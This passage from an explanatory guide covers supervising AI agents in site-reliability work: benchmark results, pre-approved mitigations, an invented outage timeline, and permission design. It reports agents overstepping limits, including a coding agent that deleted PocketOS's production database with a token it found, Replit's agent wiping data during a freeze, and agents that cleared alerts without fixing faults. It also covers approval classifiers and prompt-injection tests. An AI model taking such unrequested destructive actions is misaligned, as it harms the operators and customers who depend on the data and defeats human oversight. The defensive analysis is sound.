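In 1,638 trials the agent took every action in the reference solution, but 672 of these still failed. About half of the 672 failed only because the service hadn't recovered, typically because a backlog or duplicate records remained. Most of the others failed a safety check, and sometimes the agent had undone its own fix. In 38 trials, for example, it corrected the number of database connections and then raised it above the permitted maximum.

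After the last correct action, the best course seems to be to watch and leave the system alone. Trials with no further changes passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those with more changes. (Agents may also have made more changes because they saw that something was still wrong, so the changes needn't explain the whole difference.)

The test has only 20 tasks, and 13 of them use the chat service. Each task is worth five percentage points, so the ranking of the top models is uncertain. Half of the paper's eight authors work at two AI companies, Abundant AI and Adrenaline AI, and the others work at universities and a hospital. The agents received only minimal instructions, so some of the forbidden changes may have been reasonable guesses. The failures are still informative, because many of them would have passed a simpler test that checked only whether the alert had cleared.

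### Many faults at once

In *SRE-Marathon*, about 60 faults arrive within an hour, with around six active at a time. The software calls on the agent every two minutes, and the agent learns of a fault only through its effects.

| Benchmark | What the agent faces | When a repair counts | Best repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SREGym* | 90 separate problems | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | 78.5% |
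| *Incident-Arena* | 20 separate tasks | The service stays healthy, the repair lasts and nothing else has changed | 64.3% |
| *SRE-Marathon* | About 60 overlapping faults | The agent repairs the fault before it ends by itself | 2.4% |

The tests differ in their models and faults as well, so the table doesn't show how much each condition adds to the difficulty.

In the overall score of *SRE-Marathon*, an agent earns a third of a point for linking a fault to its alerts, another third if it then names the responsible service and the faulty component, and the last third if it then repairs the fault. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, nearly all of it for diagnosis. With Kimi K2.5 as the model, four of the methods, including Codex, left customers with 24–51% more failed or slow requests than if nobody had acted, but the same four reduced the damage with GPT-5.6 Luna.

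The 2.4% is a harsh measure because each fault disappeared after 4–12 minutes, and successful repairs typically took 7–13. Tian and colleagues also kept the cost below $8 a run, used only those two models, and did not test human engineers, who might also have struggled. But the agents often wasted time. In one run, Claude Code identified the right service, then tried two useless configuration changes and a third that the safety rules blocked. It reached the correct rollback two minutes before the fault ended, too late for the repair to take effect.

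One agent resolved a larger share of faults from start to finish when a run had fewer of them. It resolved 17% with five faults, 7% with ten and none in the full test, though the shorter runs also differed in other ways.

### The case for automatic repair

Companies have let software repair live systems for a long time. Kubernetes, a widely used program for running applications on many machines, continuously compares the state of a system with the state its operators specified. If a copy of a program crashes, Kubernetes starts another without human approval. Other software adds servers when traffic rises.

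Scripts can also outperform agents. In *SRE-Marathon*, a script with fixed rules came second with 33.5 points, while Codex and Claude Code scored between 8 and 20. The winning method used rules to group the alerts and called a language model once per round to diagnose the problem and plan a repair.

The agents are also improving quickly. In *Incident-Arena*, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 37% of trials and the newer GPT-6 Astra passed 59%. Claude Opus 5 passed 36% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%.

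Vendors already sell agents for incident response. Clark and colleagues list products from Amazon and Microsoft, as well as Devin Oncall, which its maker advertises as answering alerts first and passing them to a human when needed. *DBAgent* (Chen, Chen and colleagues) describes an agent that diagnoses incidents in production databases and recommends repairs. Its builders report that its success rate exceeds the strongest alternative's by 23%.

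There is little independent evidence on how well agents diagnose and repair live systems. Zhao and colleagues examined 22 published systems that use language models for operations. Fourteen only gave advice, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes, within narrow limits. One of those two was evaluated in a user study and the other in a set of test environments. Neither had a controlled comparison in production that measured both recovery and harm. The survey excluded marketing claims, so it could have missed companies that repair incidents automatically but publish nothing rigorous about it.

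The long record of scripted repairs supports letting an agent start a repair that people have already tested. It doesn't show whether an agent can safely decide what to do, because a script does one thing under conditions that somebody chose in advance. Even starting a tested repair carries some risk, since the fixed rules in *SRE-Marathon* left customers 11% worse off than no action.

### Mitigations to approve in advance

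A team can reasonably approve a mitigation in advance if it meets four conditions.

1. **The fault is a known one.** A program, and not just the agent's diagnosis, should confirm the signs, because agents tend to settle on the first anomaly they find.

2. **The team has tested the runbook.** A runbook is a written or scripted procedure for a particular problem. The agent should run it as it stands and not write its own version.

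3. **The effect has a limit.** The action should touch one server or a small share of customers, and the agent should be able to repeat it only a few times. Clark and colleagues report that in an older benchmark, simply restarting programs over and over "solved" 8 of 18 problems by clearing the alert without fixing the fault.

4. **Software reverses the action if it doesn't help.** The agent with the best repair rate in *SREGym* could undo a failed attempt before trying the next one, and Clark and colleagues credit its success to this. Nobody can undo a restart, so a restart has to be harmless when it fails.

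For the retailer, the list might look like this:

| Mitigation | Approve in advance? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a payment server | Yes | One at a time, each at most once an hour, while the others still respond |
| Add servers | Yes, up to a maximum | Software removes them if nothing improves within ten minutes |
| Switch off a new feature | Yes, if the team has tested the switch | Software switches it back on if nothing improves |
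| Return to the previous release | Only if the new one has not changed how it stores data | The old version may be unable to read new records |
| Empty a queue of waiting messages | No | The messages may be orders |
| Switch to the backup database | No | The latest payments may be missing from it |
| Correct or delete payment records | No | A mistake may be permanent |

An engineer who approves a narrow action in advance fully delegates that action to the agent. The engineer still receives a message each time the agent takes it, because a mitigation that runs every night is a sign that nobody has fixed the cause.

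### One outage from alert to recovery

Zhao and colleagues give the example of a payment service whose new release fills its memory. In an invented version of this outage, the retailer releases an update on Tuesday at 14:00 that keeps the details of every payment in memory to make refunds faster, and never discards them.

| Time | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 02:40 | An alert reports that more than 2% of checkouts take over ten seconds | A fixed rule |
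| 02:41 | The agent starts searching while the engineer's phone rings | The agent |
| 02:47 | The agent reports that payment requests have risen by 70% and suggests adding servers | The engineer, who asks for other explanations |
| 02:50 | The agent finds that the number of orders is unchanged and that memory use has grown on all four servers since 14:00 | The engineer, who accepts this explanation |
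| 02:52 | The agent restarts the servers one after another | The team, in advance |
| 03:00 | The alert clears | Nobody yet |
| 03:02 | The agent proposes returning to the previous version | The engineer, who refuses |
| 03:06 | The agent turns off the in-memory store on one server | The engineer |
| 03:20 | Memory use on that server is steady, and the agent changes the other three | The engineer |
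| 04:20 | The incident is over | The engineer |

The fault caused the extra requests, as in Palcuie's cache incidents. Full memory slowed the servers, so the checkout page timed out and resent each payment request. This added to the load and slowed the servers further. Adding servers would have eased the problem for a few hours.

An agent that stopped when the alert cleared at 03:00 would have left the cause unfixed. The memory had taken more than 12 hours to fill, so the outage would have returned on Wednesday afternoon, when the shop is busy.

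Before attempting the obvious repair, a rollback, the engineer asked whether the new version stored payments differently. It had already written 340 payments in a format the old version couldn't read. Rolling back would have fixed the slow checkout but broken refunds for those customers. Turning off the in-memory store instead only made refunds a little slower.

By 03:25 the checkout page was fast again, but 2,300 order confirmations were still waiting. At 60 a minute, sending them took 38 minutes. The agent compared the payment provider's list of charges with the orders and found 14 customers who had paid twice, because their first payment had gone through after the checkout page timed out. The engineer approved those refunds herself. She then watched the service for 15 minutes without changing anything before she declared the incident over.

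The next day, the agent drafts the written review from the engineers' messages. Palcuie finds Claude good at this but too quick to name a single cause. It also lacks the company history that would explain, for example, why nobody ever tested a backup system. His team tells it to insert a to-do for a human wherever it is unsure, and the review becomes official only after people have resolved every to-do. In the retailer's case, the agent would probably name the in-memory store as the cause. The developers would add that their tests never run for more than an hour, and that the release should not have changed the storage format at the same time.

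Palcuie worries that on-call engineers, like code reviewers, may lose their skill as agents take over the work, and that beginners will miss the easy incidents that used to train them. The next time checkout is slow in staging, the retailer could let a junior engineer investigate without the agent, then compare her explanation with the agent's.

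## Limiting and approving what the agent does

An agent can have far more access than its task needs. The retailer's agent only has to read one table to count last week's failed payments. If it logs in with an administrator's password, it could also delete that table.

If the administrator's password adds the one in 100,000 chance of destroying the payment records from the earlier example, the average loss in the cost model from using the count unchecked rises from 3.5 minutes to 13.5. Checking the count doesn't reduce this added risk, because the count can be right even if the agent has destroyed the records. Supervision therefore has to cover what the agent can do as well as what it produces.

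### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes the following sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. (A credential is a password or key that a program uses to prove who it is.)
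2. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a block of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.
3. It looked for an API token, a key that lets a program send commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete storage.
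4. The agent sent a single request to delete the volume, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production database and its backups. The newest backup that Crane could still find was three months old.

The deletion took nine seconds, according to Crane. The next morning, the rental companies had no record of the people who arrived to pick up cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

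Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to everything in the account and that the company's API deleted volumes immediately, with no way to undo it. The details about the staging task, the credential mismatch and the token's original purpose come only from Crane. Railway could see the request arrive, but presumably not what had happened on the developer's machine.

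Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane says Railway's tokens can't be restricted at all. Abdelwahab says the company could have chosen a token for a single project or environment, but concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Even with that restriction, a token for managing production domains might still have been able to delete production storage, because the restrictions he lists are by project and environment, not by type of action.

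Reports also differ on how much of the data was recovered. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab says the customer has all of it back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) says it was recovered "apparently in full". But Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from the last few months, perhaps because the Techzine article describes the days before Railway succeeded.

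When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This answer, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of the cause. A language model answers a question about its earlier behaviour the same way it answers any other, by generating plausible text from the conversation so far. That conversation contained the rules, the deletion and a demand for an explanation, so an apology quoting the rules was a likely response whatever led to the deletion. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* also advises treating the chatbot's own details with caution. The session log would be better evidence because it could show, for instance, whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation before it sent the request.

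### Outages at Amazon

Broad access can also turn a person's mistake into an outage. In December 2025, a fault interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, in one region. The *Financial Times* reported, according to The Decoder, that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had deleted and recreated an environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon blames user error instead, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and says the same could have happened with any developer tool or manual action.

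Both explanations can be true, because an agent can choose a harmful action and a badly configured role can allow it. Amazon has an interest in clearing a product it sells, but its remedy, mandatory peer review for production access, makes sense whether a person or an agent gives the command.

Amazon's retail site had several outages within a week in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the *Financial Times*, which linked them to the company's AI initiatives. Amazon says only one involved an AI tool and none involved code written by AI. In the outage that involved the tool, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. Requiring approval for the agent's actions wouldn't have prevented this outage, because the engineer took the action.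 A limit on how much of the site one engineer can change at once might have contained it.

### When the instruction doesn't name the target

Accidents show what can happen but not how often. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. They worded each task in 32 ways, varying how clearly it stated the action, how clearly it named the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared system. The correct action for each task was the same in every wording. The agents could act without asking for permission, and a program compared the system before and after each run.

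The agents changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the model and harness. The share of all runs was lower, 27.0–46.3%, because in many runs they took no action.

How clearly the instruction identified the target made the biggest difference. When it named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe and correct, compared with 8.6% when the wording was vaguest, such as "the old one" where several things were old. Signs of danger barely changed how often the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would spread.

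Agents exceeded their permitted scope most often in tasks on live systems. They did so in 59.8% of runs that involved deployment and traffic and 77.2% of those that involved infrastructure and monitoring, compared with at most 38% in each of the other seven areas. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to shared controls. Changing a routing rule to fix one server can affect all the servers, whereas deleting a branch affects only that branch.

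These figures can't be read as accident rates, because most of the instructions were deliberately vague and the models included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5. In a real company, the agent might also find clues to what the user meant. Vague instructions are easy to fix. The retailer's engineer should write "restart payment server 2 in production", not "restart the one that's stuck". The choice of harness also matters. The same model asked a clarifying question in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, another harness.

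### How closely people read requests

Many agents can ask for permission before they act, but people don't always read the request. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 67% among less careful code reviewers, but the difference is too small to be sure that the two groups differ.

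Developers were most careful about letting an agent read passwords and other secrets, which 21% often approved without a close look. They were least careful about access to the internet and outside services, which 36% often approved that way. Developers who read diffs paid closer attention to several risky types of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check.

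Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review. The researchers compared autonomy in 11 development activities with approval habits for seven types of action, and found this pattern in 48 of the 77 combinations. These developers showed no sign of making up for the lighter review with other safeguards. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others.

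These findings are all self-reported and don't show cause and effect. Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can also be sensible, so the 61% isn't an error rate.

According to a summary of Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) on the site jc-aiwiki, full automatic approval rose from about 20% of Claude Code sessions among new users to over 40% among those with at least 750 sessions, while the interruption rate rose from 5% to about 9%. Part of the rise in automatic approval may reflect people changing a default setting as they learn the product. Watching and interrupting can work when an agent slowly drifts off its task, but it is little use against a deletion that takes nine seconds.

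In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most requests are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a more direct test, in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and the company replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so developers may refuse dangerous commands more often on their own projects.

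The testers' attention also seemed to fade. According to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's data, they caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after more than 50 prompts. The post also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests. People may reject a plan because they want a different design, not because it is dangerous, but they evidently read plans. That makes it better to ask for approval of a plan than of a single command late in a session.

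### Letting a classifier decide

An approval classifier is a second model that checks the agent's actions in place of a person. Claude Code's version, called auto mode, blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, including 800 commands that the testers had approved. By subtraction, the testers caught only six that it had missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

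When an action is blocked, Claude Code looks for a safer alternative or asks the user, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026). After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking a person for approval.

Anthropic developed the classifier and has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but outside companies have tested it too. Apollo Research found that it missed 12% of simulated attacks designed to expose its weaknesses, and 7% after improvements. Trajectory Labs tried 720 prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads), and none succeeded against Claude models in auto mode.

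An 89% success rate is much better than the testers managed, but it isn't enough to protect irreplaceable data. If an agent attempts ten dangerous commands in a year and the classifier has an independent 89% chance of catching each one, there is a 69% chance that at least one gets through. Techzine's *Claude Code gets auto mode to reduce interruptions* notes that the classifier can also allow risky actions when the user's intent is unclear or when it has little information about the environment. Anthropic still advises people to review changes to production systems.

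### Instructions and enforced limits

Crane says PocketOS had given its agent explicit safety rules. About nine months before the PocketOS deletion, Replit's agent wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives, although its user, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reports the Replit incident from Lemkin's posts.

Both restrictions were instructions, meaning text in the model's input. Such text makes some actions less likely, but the harness still runs whatever the model requests. An enforced limit works outside the model. In the database program PostgreSQL, for example, two lines create an account that can read the retailer's payments and do nothing else to them:

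```sql
CREATE ROLE payment_lookup LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON payments TO payment_lookup;
```

If an agent with this account tries to delete a payment, the database returns an error, whether the agent misread the task, forgot a rule in a long session or followed a malicious instruction in a document.

Instructions are still useful because they can express things that permissions can't, such as "ask me if a refund looks unusual". In the cost model, a good instruction lowers the chance of an error, p, while an enforced limit lowers the largest possible loss, L.

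But a limit protects only the routes it covers. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, during which the user could undo them, but the agent used the API, which had no such delay. Crane alerted the company within ten minutes, so the delay would have left ample time to undo the deletion. Railway has since added the delay to the API. A read-only account also doesn't help much if the agent can open a file that contains an administrator's password.

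Ji and colleagues recommend a further limit in the operating system, which could hold a mass deletion until someone outside the session confirms it.

### What each safeguard stops

The last column applies each safeguard to the PocketOS deletion, as Crane and Abdelwahab describe it.

| Safeguard | What it does | What gets past it | At PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Make unwanted actions less likely | Whatever the model does anyway | Failed, according to Crane |
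| Permission prompts | Let a person refuse | Requests that people approve from habit or can't interpret | Might have failed, since the request identified the volume only by a code |
| Approval classifier | Blocks many destructive actions | Actions that look harmless without further facts | Might have blocked it |
| Sandbox | Cuts the agent off from other files and networks | Damage inside it or through permitted connections | Would have stopped it by hiding the token |
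| Read-only credentials | Refuse every change | Data leaks, and queries that overload a database | Would have stopped it |
| Short-lived credentials | Stop working after minutes or hours | Misuse before they expire | An expired token would have failed |
| Separate environments | Keep staging mistakes out of production | Credentials that work in both | Failed, because the token worked in both |
| Dry run | Shows what an action would change | Changes that nobody reads or the preview omits | Could have revealed the production volume |
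| Independent backups | Restore lost data | Leaked data, and anything newer than the last copy | A recent copy that PocketOS controlled would have shortened the outage |
| Action logs | Show afterwards what happened | Everything, since they prevent nothing | Could have settled what rests on Crane's account |

Sandboxes are among the strongest ways to limit an agent, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls them high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability. A developer who gets tired of this may switch the sandbox off, so it helps to set one up once for the whole team.

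Logs are easy to keep, but only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues recorded or audited what their agents did. The agent shouldn't be able to edit its log or the backups, and the backups belong in a separate account that its credentials can't access.

### Settings for the three levels

| Setting | Full delegation | Supervised collaboration | Heavy supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Read-only, for the necessary data | Can change its own copy of the code, with no access to production | Read-only for production, plus a short-lived key for each approved change |
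| Where the agent works | Sandbox connected to a copy of the data | Sandbox with the code and invented test data | Sandbox connected to live logs and measurements |
| What it does without asking | All permitted searches | Edits and tests inside the sandbox | Searches, and mitigations the team has approved in advance |
| What a person approves | Nothing | The plan, new dependencies and the merge | Every other change to the live system |
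| What the system refuses | Any change | Merging without review, releasing, editing the acceptance tests | Deleting data or backups, changing its own permissions |
| How to undo a mistake | Nothing to undo in the data | Version control | A tested way back, and independent backups |
| Who looks at the log | An analyst, for occasional samples | The reviewer, along with the diff | The engineer, during the incident |

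For the payment lookup, the agent gets the read-only account and queries a copy of the database, so a badly written query can't slow down the checkout. The account has no access to customers' names or card details, which the count doesn't need, and the sandbox blocks all network access except to the database and the model. With these limits, no action needs the manager's approval, and permission prompts would only teach the manager to approve them without reading.

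For the refund change, the agent can edit files and run tests freely because the sandbox contains no real orders or production passwords. It can open a pull request, but the version control system blocks the merge until a developer approves it. The release pipeline, which is the software that tests and releases new code, often holds production credentials. An agent that can change the pipeline's settings may be able to use those credentials without seeing them, so a person should also approve any change to these settings before the pipeline runs it.

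In the payment outage, the agent can search everything relevant at once but can restart servers only through the team's own script, which handles one server at a time. For anything else, it has to send the engineer a request. When it proposed turning off the in-memory store, a good request would have looked like this:

- **Action:** turn off the in-memory payment store
- **Target:** production, payment server 1 of 4
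- **Effect:** refunds on this server become slower
- **Undo:** turn it back on, which takes about a minute
- **Evidence:** memory use has risen since the 14:00 release

The software that carries out the action should fill in the target server itself, because the agent may be wrong about which server it is about to change. Once the engineer approves the change, the software issues a key that works only for that change on that server and expires after ten minutes. She had about five such decisions to make that night, few enough to read each request properly. If she needs to do something the agent isn't allowed to do, such as correcting a payment record, she uses her own account on a different machine so that the agent can't find her password.

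The retailer should test these limits before it relies on them. An engineer can log in to staging with the agent's credentials and try to delete a payment, merge an unreviewed change and connect to production. All three attempts should fail. The engineer should also search the sandbox for forgotten keys and restore a backup to check that it works.
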